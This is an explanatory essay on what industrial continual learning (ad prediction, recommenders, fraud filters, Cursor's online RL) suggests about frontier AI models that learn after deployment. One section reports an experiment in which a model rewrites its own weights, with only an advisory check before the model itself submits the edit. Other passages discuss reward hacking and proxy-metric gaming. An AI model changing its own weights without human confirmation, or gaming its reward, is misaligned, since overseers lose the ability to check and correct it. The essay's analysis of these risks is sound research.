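# What Industrial Continual Learning Predicts for Frontier AI Models That Learn After Deployment

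## What does it mean for a model to keep learning after deployment, and does any frontier model do it?

Continual learning means updating a model repeatedly on new experience without retraining it from scratch. Companies have run some models this way for well over a decade. They retrain models that predict ad clicks, recommenders for video and shopping feeds, and filters for spam and abuse on live data, because last month's clicks and spam are a poor guide to today's. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly don't learn this way. The developer trains the model, tests it, releases it, and leaves it unchanged until a replacement is ready.

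Developers have strong reasons to change that, and industrial experience may show what could go wrong. But people use "learning after deployment" to mean at least four different things, and only some resemble what an advertising model does.

### Weights, training and release

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers inside a network of simple connected units. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI publication Transformer, describes each weight as the strength of one connection, or how much one unit's activity influences another's. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how wrong the output is, and computes the direction in which a small change to each weight would have made it less wrong. Together, these directions are called the gradient. The program adjusts the weights slightly in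 those directions and moves on to the next example.

In the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of text. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a reward signal scores each one, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the scores come from human judgements, researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer saves versions of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and eventually tests one and releases it.

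From then on the model is frozen. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job has no effect on its weights.

### Four ways a deployed system can change

The cheapest way for a deployed model to keep learning is to leave its weights alone and change the text it is given. A model takes account of everything in its context window, which holds the conversation so far and whatever else the product inserts. When Anthropic's model Claude appears to remember a user, the product has saved notes from earlier chats in a separate database and is consulting them, according to Transformer. A web search by ChatGPT or Gemini works similarly. Much of what companies sell as "self-improving" also works this way. Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (2026) describes a development pattern that anyone can use. Anthropic does not give customers Claude's weights, so the improvement is almost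 certainly in the instructions and notes around the model. Researchers also study this approach under the name of continual learning. *Learning on the Job* (2026), for example, studies agents (models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools) that learn from deployment feedback with frozen weights.

Periodic new releases do change the weights, but only between versions. These releases have become very frequent. Last Week in AI (2026) reported that, in a single stretch of September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on about the 22nd and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, while Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. That autumn Palazzolo, in *Anthropic Readies Model That Reads Users' Intentions Better*, counted more than a dozen new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within a month. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Nathan Lambert had predicted iterative improvements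 that would feel like continual learning, but he distinguished them from a model that updates its own parameters after noticing how it failed.

Talk of "self-improvement" adds to the confusion about learning after deployment. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude was helping to develop its own next version (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*). On November 29 Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind credited "recursive self-improvement" for the lab's faster launches. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) explains that this means AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Both companies are describing a tool for building the next model, which does not change the Gemini or Claude that customers are already using.

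Frequent retraining on usage data is the pattern closest to the industrial one. The developer trains the model on what users did with its outputs and ships the result within hours or days. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has done this with its Composer model, at one point shipping a new checkpoint every five hours, according to daily.dev's summary of the company's account. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, a frontier developer, had acquired Cursor and described its own new model, Grok 4.5, as "trained alongside Cursor". That description doesn't establish whether Grok itself gets regular updates from coding sessions. SpaceXAI may already have been updating Grok weekly in early 2026. Aigazine described a weekly cycle for the Grok 4.20 beta in which the company deployed a version, collected user feedback, trained, and validated the result in A/B tests (experiments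 that give random groups of users different versions). Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026) also reported that Musk had confirmed weekly upgrades and asked users for feedback. These sources are weak, one of them is a vendor's blog, and they describe a beta that was due to end in March.

The form of continual learning that goes furthest updates a model's weights while it is in use, with no separate training run or release. This is still at the research stage. Google's Titans design puts a small memory module beside a frozen core model, and the module adjusts its weights whenever the input is surprising. Its successor, Nested Learning, splits the network into fast layers that update at once and slow layers that hold steady. The model that demonstrated Nested Learning had at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion for Google's flagship model at the time. Bing Liu, who wrote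 a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

As of early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind rely on context, memory and rapid releases. None of them has announced a general-purpose model whose weights change as customers use it, though that is only weak evidence about what they run internally. Google lets business customers train small add-on layers, known as LoRA adapters, on top of Gemini, but the base model stays fixed. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" during 2026, but no lab has publicly shown that it has done this.

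### Why developers want it

The most obvious reason for a model to keep learning after deployment is that its knowledge goes stale. A frozen model has no information from after its training data ends, except what someone puts in its context. A second reason is that a frozen model repeats its mistakes. If it misreads a company's filing system today, it will misread it the same way tomorrow unless its context includes a note with the correction.

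Much of the experience models gain in deployment also goes to waste. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that 30 to 50 percent of a lab's computing goes to inference (running finished models for users) and complains that almost none of it improves the model. Malde, a speaker at a 2026 engineering conference, made the same point and estimated inference at hundreds of trillions of tokens a day, though AI Engineer (2026) notes that he gave neither a source nor a scope for the number.

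Patel also argues that deployment is the only source of data for some skills, which is a better argument than the one about waste. Reinforcement learning works well for tasks like coding, which a thousand copies of a model can attempt in identical sandboxes. It suits computer use less well. Checking whether an order went through is easy, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising the same checkout. Nobody can rerun a court case, an election or the founding of a company, and the outcome takes months or years. If models are to learn such things from experience, they have to get that experience in deployment.

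### What has held it back

A single unrepeatable outcome is also very hard to learn from, because gradient training needs huge numbers of examples. Patel repeats a rough estimate that it learns from examples one millionth as efficiently as humans do. So the online learners that companies have shipped each pool data from all their users to learn one thing. His example is Cursor Tab, a code-completion model that handles more than 400 million requests a day and trains on whether programmers accept its suggested edits. He knows of no shipped model that learns different things for different users. One user's sessions don't contain enough data for gradient training.

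Will Brown (2026), who works on reinforcement learning, wrote in July that reinforcement learning directly in production "doesn't really work outside of narrow settings like RLHF". He would instead have developers take tasks from records of real use, build simulations that resemble those records, and train the model there, where it can try each task many times. This is still learning from use in a loose sense, but the training attempts no longer come from interactions with live users. Brown's post offers a judgement from experience and no data, but it is consistent with Patel's example, since accepting or rejecting an edit is a very narrow signal.

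Patel places his hope in a technique called on-policy self-distillation. After a model has worked with someone for a week, its context contains what it learned on the job. Training then pushes the base model, which lacks that context, to make the same predictions on real tasks as the copy that has it. This gives a training signal at every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole session, and it needs no outside grader. He imagines users giving a thumbs up or down at the end of the week to decide whether the lessons enter the weights. The technique assumes that what the model learned in context was right.

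Another obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or habits when a network trains on new data. Testing is also an obstacle, because a deployed model's benchmark reports, safety reviews and customers' integration tests all apply to a particular set of weights and may no longer hold once those weights change. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls this "loss of certification" the binding constraint on learning in deployment, ahead of computing time. The abstract of a 2025 keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, raises a similar concern about alignment, since many methods for shaping a model's behaviour also assume one static base model.

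Another objection is that weight updates are unnecessary because notes and longer context windows will be enough. Lambert, quoted in Transformer, calls continual learning the "ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe" and argues that scaling alone will produce something indistinguishable from it. Patel responds by comparing how much information context and weights store per token. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, each token in the context takes up 320 kilobytes of working memory, while training on 15 trillion tokens left about 0.075 bits per token in the weights, a difference of roughly 35 million times. Context cannot grow forever because it keeps nearly everything, whereas weights have to compress what they store. Patel concedes that some ideas for reducing context's memory use already work, so the comparison does not rule out relying on context.

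Some experimental evidence suggests that context is not always enough. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating an 8-billion-parameter model on three unrelated subjects in sequence (using software tools, answering financial questions, and biology), with 500 training examples each. A method that only rewrites the model's instructions gained almost 40 percent on the financial questions, then lost nearly all of it once the biology stage began. A form of self-distillation, in which the model's previous version acts as its teacher, was the only method to finish all three at or above its starting level. In a separate test on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, reinforcement learning adapted best but was sensitive to noise in the reward. Notes held up better in multi-step agent tasks, where a written playbook and fine-tuning both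 beat the unmodified model. The paper tested only one small model, and frontier models make much better use of their context, so the results probably understate what notes can do for them.

Researchers disagree about how much depends on continual learning. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers for a technical reason why superintelligence might still not exist in 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra answered that models might never generalise well beyond what people put into training environments, and that continual learning might remain unsolved, but he thought this unlikely.

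### A model that edits its own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) examines weight changes outside ordinary training. The researchers gave an open model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, access to its own weights and blocked all gradient computation, so any change to the weights had to come from code the model wrote itself.

At the start of a session, the model answers 256 practice math problems and receives a report on how it failed. In each turn after that, it can run Python code that reads or replaces weights, answer practice problems with and without its current edit, or inspect its hidden states, the internal vectors it computes for each token. It can run itself up to 20 times and run code up to 200 times. The software blocks edits to the input and output layers. It also blocks scaling a whole block of weights by a constant, which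 would act like a change to the sampling settings.

The edited and unedited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. For $m$ problems with $n$ answers each, the estimated effect of an edit is

$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(g^{1}_{ij} - g^{0}_{ij}\right)$$

where $g^{1}_{ij}$ is 1 if the edited model gets its $j$-th answer to problem $i$ right and 0 if not, and $g^{0}_{ij}$ is the same for the unedited model. Before the model submits an edit, the software runs this comparison once more on 256 reserved problems that the session could not touch. The model sees the result and replies "submit" or "withdraw".

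Fan and colleagues report the first eight sessions under these rules. Five ended in withdrawal and three in a submitted edit. The best edit, from session 8, raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 percent on 490 problems that no session had seen, with eight answers per problem. This is the 6.6-point gain reported in the abstract, and its 95 percent interval is 5.0 to 8.1 points. Session 2's edit gained 4.0 points, and session 1's gained 0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

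The winning edit adds 0.5 to one setting in all 48 of the model's linear-attention layers. According to the model, this makes the layers' running memory of the text fade faster. The base model often reached an answer and then repeated a sentence until it hit the token limit. With the edit, the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6 to 26.1 percent. That drop is slightly larger than the gain in accuracy, which suggests that accuracy rose because the model finished more often. There is little sign that it learned any mathematics.

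The result also doesn't show a model that keeps improving. Every session restarts from the base weights, so session 8 didn't build on session 2. Fan and colleagues stress that accuracy "only rises" across the eight sessions, but each submitted edit replaced the previous one and was checked against the base model, not against the version it replaced. If session 8 had come before session 2, accuracy would have risen to 63.8 and then fallen to 61.3. The reserved problems would not have prevented the drop, because session 2's edit scored higher on them than session 8's (6.6 points against 2.5).

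Smaller models in the same family did worse. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. The 4-billion-parameter model broke itself in its own tests and withdrew, and the 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that lowered its score from 47.5 percent to zero. Fan and colleagues interpret this as an ability that emerges with scale, but their evidence is about one session per model size.

The experiment also falls well short of learning on the job, because the practice problems came with reference answers and no user was involved. It does show that a mid-sized open model can usefully change its own weights in a few hours on a single graphics processor, without a training pipeline, which is where industrial developers put many of their checks. The only check before submission was advisory, and the model made the final decision. Fan and colleagues recommend that a person confirm every such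 edit after it has been tested for safety as well as task performance.

### What the industrial record is for

If frontier developers let their models learn from use, experience with advertising models, recommenders and abuse filters could mislead us about what follows in two ways. First, the causes of failure may differ. A click predictor has a single narrow output and usually gets feedback within moments on whether it was right. A model that handles a firm's legal correspondence has neither advantage, so a failure that looks familiar may have a different source and may not respond to the usual fix. Second, the stakes may differ even where the causes match. When a bad update reaches an advertising model, the company loses some revenue until engineers restore the previous checkpoint. An agent may have sent messages and run code by then, and restoring its old weights does not undo those actions.

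## What is the record of industrial models that never stop training?

Search advertising gave companies an early reason to train models continuously. Google can charge an advertiser only when someone clicks on an ad. In *SRE for ML* (2021), Todd Underwood, who founded the team that keeps Google's machine learning systems running, points out that a bad ad costs money to find and serve, angers the user and earns nothing. So Google wants to estimate the chance of a click for every ad it might show, and the estimates have to keep up with new ads and searches.

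### One turn of the ad-click cycle

McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, describe the model that made these estimates. Suppose someone searches for running shoes. Software finds ads whose keywords match the search, and an auction decides which of them appear, in what order, and what each advertiser pays for a click. Besides the advertisers' bids, the auction needs the model's estimate for each ad. The model works from features such as the words in the search and the words in the ad. Billions of features are possible, but typically only a few hundred apply to any one case. Each has a weight, and the model adds up the weights that apply and converts the total into a probability:

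$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot x}}$$

Here $x$ records which features are present and $w$ holds the weights.

Google shows the ad, and the person either clicks or doesn't. A click becomes the label $y = 1$, and its absence becomes $y = 0$. A streaming service matches the click to the search that led to it within seconds. The simplest form of the update is then

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(p - y)\,x$$

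where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the model predicted a 2 percent chance and the person clicked, $p - y$ is $-0.98$, and the weights of the features present go up. If the person didn't click, it is $0.02$, and they go down a little. One click therefore moves the weights 49 times as far as one non-click. If people really do click one time in 50, the pushes cancel out and the weights stay roughly where they are.

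Google's algorithm refines this by setting many weights to exactly zero, which saves memory, and by giving each weight its own learning rate. The weight for a common word then stabilizes, while the weight for a rare word can still change quickly. Separate learning rates cut the model's ranking error by 11.2 percent, in a setting where McMahan and colleagues consider 1 percent a large improvement.

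Testing the model takes little extra work, because it has to predict the outcome of each event before learning from it, and engineers can score those predictions. They collect the results hourly and break them down by country, search topic and page layout, since a small average gain can hide a loss in one country. They compare each variant with a baseline on the same data, because click rates drift during the day. Google then copies the trained model to many data centres, where it scores ads and so helps produce the labels it trains on next. McMahan and colleagues don't give the interval between updates.

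A later study, *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021), measured how often Google's pipelines updated their models. It covered 3,000 pipelines and more than 450,000 trained models over four months. The average pipeline updated its models seven times a day, and about 1 percent did so more than 100 times a day. But only one retraining in four led to a deployment. Some new versions were no better than the old one, some failed a validation check, and sometimes the deployment system held a version back to avoid overload.

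### How much fresh data is worth

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has built a faster loop. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system whose models have two kinds of weights. One kind is stored in a table with a row of numbers (an embedding) for each user, video or other item. The other makes up an ordinary neural network, shared by all users, that combines these rows into a prediction. A whole model takes up several terabytes, too much to copy every minute, so the system sends out only the rows that have changed. 100,000 changed rows take up about 400 megabytes. The shared network changes more slowly, and ByteDance updates it once a day, when traffic is low.

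Recommenders are an exception to Patel's remark that no shipped model learns different things for different users, though he was talking about systems like chatbots and coding tools. Recommenders routinely learn about each user separately, because each user has a row, and a click mostly changes the rows for that user and that item. A language model has no row per user, and almost all of its weights resemble ByteDance's shared network, the part the company updates least often.

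Liu and colleagues tested how much frequent updates help, using a public set of ad clicks covering seven days. They trained a model on the first five days and replayed the last two in slices, with the model predicting each slice before training on it. They scored it by AUC, the percent chance that a model ranks a random clicked ad above a random unclicked one, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A model that stopped learning after day five scored about 79.4. Updating every five hours raised this to 79.66, every hour to 79.78, and every half hour to 79.80. Most of the gain came from the move to five-hour updates, and going from hourly to half-hourly updates added just 0.02 points.

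In a seven-day live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training beat batch training by between 14 and 18 percent in AUC, compared with less than half a percent on the same relative scale in the replay. Liu and colleagues don't state how long the batch model in the live test had gone without retraining, so much of the difference may come from comparing against a very stale model. The live result is good evidence that a stale ad model loses accuracy, but weak evidence that updates have to come every minute.

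More recent systems show the same pattern. *X-split Argus* (2026) describes a production click model that its developers fine-tune daily on the latest three days of data. Each update reaches users one to two days later. The developers chose this schedule after freezing the weights and testing the model up to four days later, while keeping each user's history current. The frozen model's advantage over the existing production system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. Fresh inputs did not fully make up for old weights in this case, though the daily loss was small. Frontier developers face the same question of whether they can when they give a frozen model new notes and search results.

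How often to refresh therefore depends partly on how much computation it takes. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) describes a system that summarises a user's history and recalculates the summary only when the user clicks an ad. Recalculating after every event would keep the summary more current but take much more computation, and the summary loses quality slowly. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) proposes a way to update with less computation. Machines that serve predictions would train small LoRA adapters when idle. Every hour they would take a full set of weights from the central training cluster so that local changes don't build up into drift.

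### Where the labels come from

A recommender predicts what a person will click, watch or buy, and the person's next action supplies the label. Huyen (2022), in *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, calls these natural labels. The label for a short video arrives within seconds, while the label for a long article may take minutes or hours. A company that recommends clothes has to wait weeks for the customer to try them on. Most negative labels are guesses, because people rarely say that they don't want something. The developer picks a waiting period and labels an item negative if the person hasn't acted on it by then. Twitter's advertising team found that most clicks came within five minutes but some came hours later, so a short wait labels some real clicks as negatives.

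An abuse filter predicts whether a message, account or payment is harmful, which users' ordinary behaviour seldom reveals. Its labels come from users' reports, human reviewers and formal disputes. Some spam reports arrive quickly, but fraud labels take longer. Huyen puts the typical window for disputing a card payment at one to three months, and a bank can presume that an undisputed payment was legitimate only after that window closes. By then a faulty model may have let through enough fraud to bankrupt a small business. Blocking a payment also removes evidence, because the customer never gets the chance to dispute it. And unlike most people choosing a video, some of the people whose activity is filtered are trying to fool the model.

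Slow labels limit how much frequent retraining can help. A fraud model that relied on disputes for its labels could update every minute and still be learning about payments from months before. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, faces a related limit with the model in *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025), which estimates how individual users respond to product changes. The model learns from experiments, so Snap trains it weekly, and each update uses the experiments that have just finished.

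### What breaks

Most recorded outages in one of Google's oldest continuous pipelines had little to do with machine learning, according to *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020), which sorted them by cause. Huyen gives the count as 60 out of 96, over about 15 years. Many of the 60 came from distributed systems, in which large numbers of machines have to work together and a scheduler might, for example, run steps in the wrong order. Others came from data handling, as when software joined records from two sources incorrectly. McGlohon, in *Demystifying ML in Production*, adds poorly validated rollouts, overloaded servers and unexpected interactions between systems. Her slides on the same study give a slightly different split, with 30 percent of the failures inherent to machine learning and 40 percent inherent to distributed systems.

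These faults still hurt the model. It goes stale if the pipeline stalls, and it learns from the wrong labels if the pipeline mislabels data. On a monitoring dashboard, either fault can look like a change in users. Huyen says a large share of apparent shifts in data come from internal errors, such as software filling in missing values badly. A real change in demand or supply can also look like a fault in the model. Underwood (2021), in *Nothing to Recommend It*, describes a fictional yarn shop whose recommendations turn strange and whose revenue falls. The engineers suspect the model, but warm weather has shifted demand to light yarn and the supplier has run out.

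However, the Google study is biased because it counts only failures that somebody noticed and wrote up as outages. A model that slowly learns to favour sensational videos causes no outage, so it would not be among the 96. The count also doesn't measure severity. Huyen argues that failures specific to machine learning can be more dangerous than other failures because they are harder to detect and fix.

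Anthropic's frozen models offer a useful test of the finding, since they take continual training out of the picture. In August and early September 2025 users complained that Claude had got worse. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, noted that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the decline to three faults in the machinery around the model:

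- Some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 percent of requests at first. A routine load-balancing change then raised the share to 16 percent in the worst hour of August 31.
- A misconfiguration on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code.
- A bug in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for a chip, sometimes made the system discard the most probable next token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, and engineers exposed it when they removed the workaround.

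All three would fit on McGlohon's list. Underwood, by then head of reliability at Anthropic, apologized for "a rough summer", according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

Anthropic was slow to find the faults. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. According to Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), users' reports helped isolate the bugs. Underwood had warned in his talk about the yarn shop that model quality is hard to monitor and that the public often notices problems first.

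In a similar case in spring 2026, users complained about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes in the product. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. A new instruction limited the text between the model's actions to 25 words. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3 percent drop. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) confirms that the weights were not involved.

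Both cases support the Google finding and show that such faults can occur without continual training. Continual training could make them worse, though. In 2026 Anthropic could quickly rule out its central service and concentrate on the product around it. If the model's weights had been changing several times a day, every complaint would have had one more possible cause. A model that trains on users' reactions would also have learned from conversations in which a server had garbled its answers or a bug had deleted its reasoning, and fixing those faults would not have undone that training.

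### When the metric is wrong

A continuously trained model can also fail while every part of the pipeline works. This happens when the developer trains it on a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, and improving the metric no longer brings the model closer to that goal.

Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos largely by how likely people were to click on them. Covington, Adams and Sargin, three Google engineers, wrote in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016) that ranking by clicks often promotes deceptive videos that viewers don't finish. YouTube switched to watch time. In the version they describe, the change takes only a small adjustment to the kind of model Google used for ads. The ranking model still learns from clicked and unclicked videos, but each clicked one counts in proportion to how long the person watched. If YouTube shows $N$ videos,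 and people click on $k$ of them and watch for times $T_1, \dots, T_k$, the odds that the model learns are

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} T_i}{N - k}$$

When clicks are rare, $N - k$ is close to $N$, so this is roughly the average watch time per video shown. A video with a misleading thumbnail that gets many clicks but only ten seconds of viewing now ranks low.

Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, recalled in 2021 that views fell by 20 percent as soon as the company made the change. The new ranking would have failed an A/B test based on views, but YouTube went ahead because its managers had decided that views were the wrong thing to count.

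Watch time was also an imperfect measure, because people can spend an hour on something and regret it. YouTube later added surveys that ask viewers whether a video was worth their time. In 2019 it began to recommend less of what it calls borderline content, and reported that Americans spent 70 percent less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. People disagree about how much harm the watch-time metric had done. *Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2021) tracked the web browsing of about 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019 and found no evidence that recommendations were systematically leading people to far-right videos.

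In January 2018 Facebook announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", and Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the site. The company turned this idea into a points system for training and ranking. Hagey and Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from internal documents, that a like was worth one point, a reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the two people were. Angry arguments produce many comments, and Facebook's own researchers warned that the new ranking was having unhealthy effects on political and news content. One European political party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative, and blamed the algorithm.

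Some of the best evidence comes from Facebook removing parts of the formula. Merrill and Oremus of the Washington Post reported in 2021 that the company had eventually cut the value of an "angry" reaction to zero. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and violent content, while their overall activity did not fall. This shows fairly directly that one term in the metric had been causing harm with little benefit.

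It is harder to show that the ranking changed people's opinions. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment, run with Facebook's parent company Meta, that gave consenting users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the site and saw fewer uncivil posts, but more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their measured political attitudes barely changed. The experiment could have missed an effect, because three months is short, the people around these users still had the ordinary feed, and Facebook had emergency election measures in force for part of the period. The documents establish what the metric rewarded and give good reason to think that publishers and parties adapted to it, but its effect on what voters believed remains uncertain.

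The hourly checks in Google's ad system would not have caught either problem. They measure how well a model predicts clicks, and a model can predict clicks or comments extremely well even when the company regrets what it is encouraging. Frequent retraining also helps a model keep up with publishers as they discover what the metric rewards, so the feed can keep promoting whatever currently scores well. People at both companies had to look at evidence from outside the metric to decide that the target was wrong.

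### What made continuous training workable

Companies kept training through all of this because their situation was forgiving in several ways:

- The outputs were narrow. An ad model produces one probability, so engineers can score billions of predictions automatically and compare the results across countries and topics.
- Labels were plentiful and cheap. Users supplied them by using the product. McMahan and colleagues had so many that they could discard a large share of the searches without clicks, count the remaining ones more heavily to compensate, and lose very little accuracy.
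- Most changes were local. In a system like ByteDance's, a strange day of clicks from one person mainly alters that person's row, and the network that everyone shares averages over millions of others.
- A single error cost little. A badly chosen ad wastes a space on a page. Fraud filters are a partial exception, as are feeds that carry political news, where small errors add up across a whole population.
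- Engineers could usually reverse a bad update. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), a study based on interviews with practitioners, found them relying on rollbacks, staff on call and hand-written rules that block incorrect outputs. ByteDance saves its training machines' weights only once a day, because losing a day of updates on one machine in a thousand makes almost no difference. Restoring old weights was of less use against a bad metric, since it did nothing about the habits that publishers had already formed.

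## What happened when language models were trained on live user feedback?

A few companies have trained language models on their own users' reactions and published what happened. Four of these cases are detailed enough to compare with the industrial record. Two involved coding models that Cursor trained continuously. Cursor released new weights to users within hours and used those users' reactions in the next round of training. The other two cases were single updates to chatbots. Meta ran one as an experiment, and OpenAI released the other to ChatGPT users in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. No company has described in similar detail a general-purpose chatbot that trains continuously on its users' approval, so predictions about one have to combine evidence about continuous training from the coding models with evidence about training on approval from the chatbots.

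### Code completion is close to ad prediction

Cursor Tab, which handles more than 400 million requests a day, is about as close to an ad-click model as a language model gets. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the model predicts the next edit. If its confidence is high enough, the editor shows the prediction, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The programmer reacts almost immediately, and a bad suggestion is only a brief distraction.

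Cursor wanted to reduce those distractions. GitHub's rival product, Copilot, had already tackled the problem much as an ad system would. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, cites a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that Copilot ran a small logistic regression model beside the main one. It was the same type of model as Google's click predictor, with 11 inputs such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If its score was below 15 percent, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to train the language model itself to stop producing suggestions that people would reject.

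In the example reward that Cursor gives, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above 0.25. A model that maximizes this reward makes a suggestion when it has a better than one-in-four chance of acceptance and otherwise shows nothing. The two numbers express a judgement about what an interruption costs, since one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. For any other threshold $t$, the developer would score an acceptance at $1-t$ and a rejection at $-t$. The reward that Cursor really uses is more complicated. It also takes account of the length of the suggestion and of the chance to jump to another place in the code and suggest something there.

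To raise the average reward, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. "Policy" here means the model, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each action $a$ (a suggestion, or none) in each state $s$ (the code as it stands). With weights $\theta$ and reward $R$, the direction in which to change the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

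The gradient on the right is the change that would make the action more likely. Multiplying it by the reward makes actions that scored well more likely and those that scored badly less likely. The average is over actions sampled from the current model, $\pi_\theta$. After one update, the reactions already collected are to the previous model's actions, so Cursor has to give the new checkpoint to users and collect new reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per step.

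Cursor updates Tab often for a different reason than advertisers update ad-click models. Frequent updates help an ad-click model keep up as people's behavior changes, though in ByteDance's replay of ad clicks, updating more often than every five hours added little. Because an ad-click model only predicts what people do, it can learn from clicks on ads that an older version chose. Tab's training requires on-policy data, meaning data from the same version of the model that Cursor is updating, so Tab needs a short update cycle even if programmers' habits never change.

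In September 2025 Cursor reported that its new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one and that users accepted them at a rate 28 percent higher. Since $0.79 \times 1.28$ is about 1.01, users with the same traffic accepted about as many suggestions as before. This matters because a model could also raise its accept rate by making very few suggestions, which would reduce the number accepted. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of the new model's 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Cursor doesn't give the old accept rate or explain how it ran the comparison, and accepting a suggestion doesn't prove that the code is right. Still, this looks like a real improvement, and Cursor mentions no reward hacking.

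*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent that uses a different signal for the same task. It waits until a programmer has finished with the place where the model made its suggestion, then treats the code there as the right answer. A second language model trims that code to the length of one suggestion, and filters remove broken code and leaked passwords. The accept rate among programmers at Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent over five months, during which the developers kept refining this process. Because the model is trained to reproduce what people wrote rather than to raise a score, it has fewer ways to exploit the feedback. Dong and colleagues point out that it can still learn bad habits, since the code someone leaves behind may be a quick workaround. Their main training set was a fixed collection of 50,000 examples, so Echo provides evidence about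 the value of users' corrections but little about continuous updating.

### A coding agent finds the gaps in its reward

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, carries out a programmer's request by reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. Cursor first trains it in simulated coding environments, which can reproduce the computer quite faithfully but not the person giving the instructions. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) described how the company had added a second kind of training that uses real users.

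Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights, and tests the result, partly on its own benchmark, CursorBench. If nothing has become significantly worse, it deploys the new checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly on-policy. Even then, the signal is noisy, and each update needs a large batch of interactions. Jackson and colleagues add that staler data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

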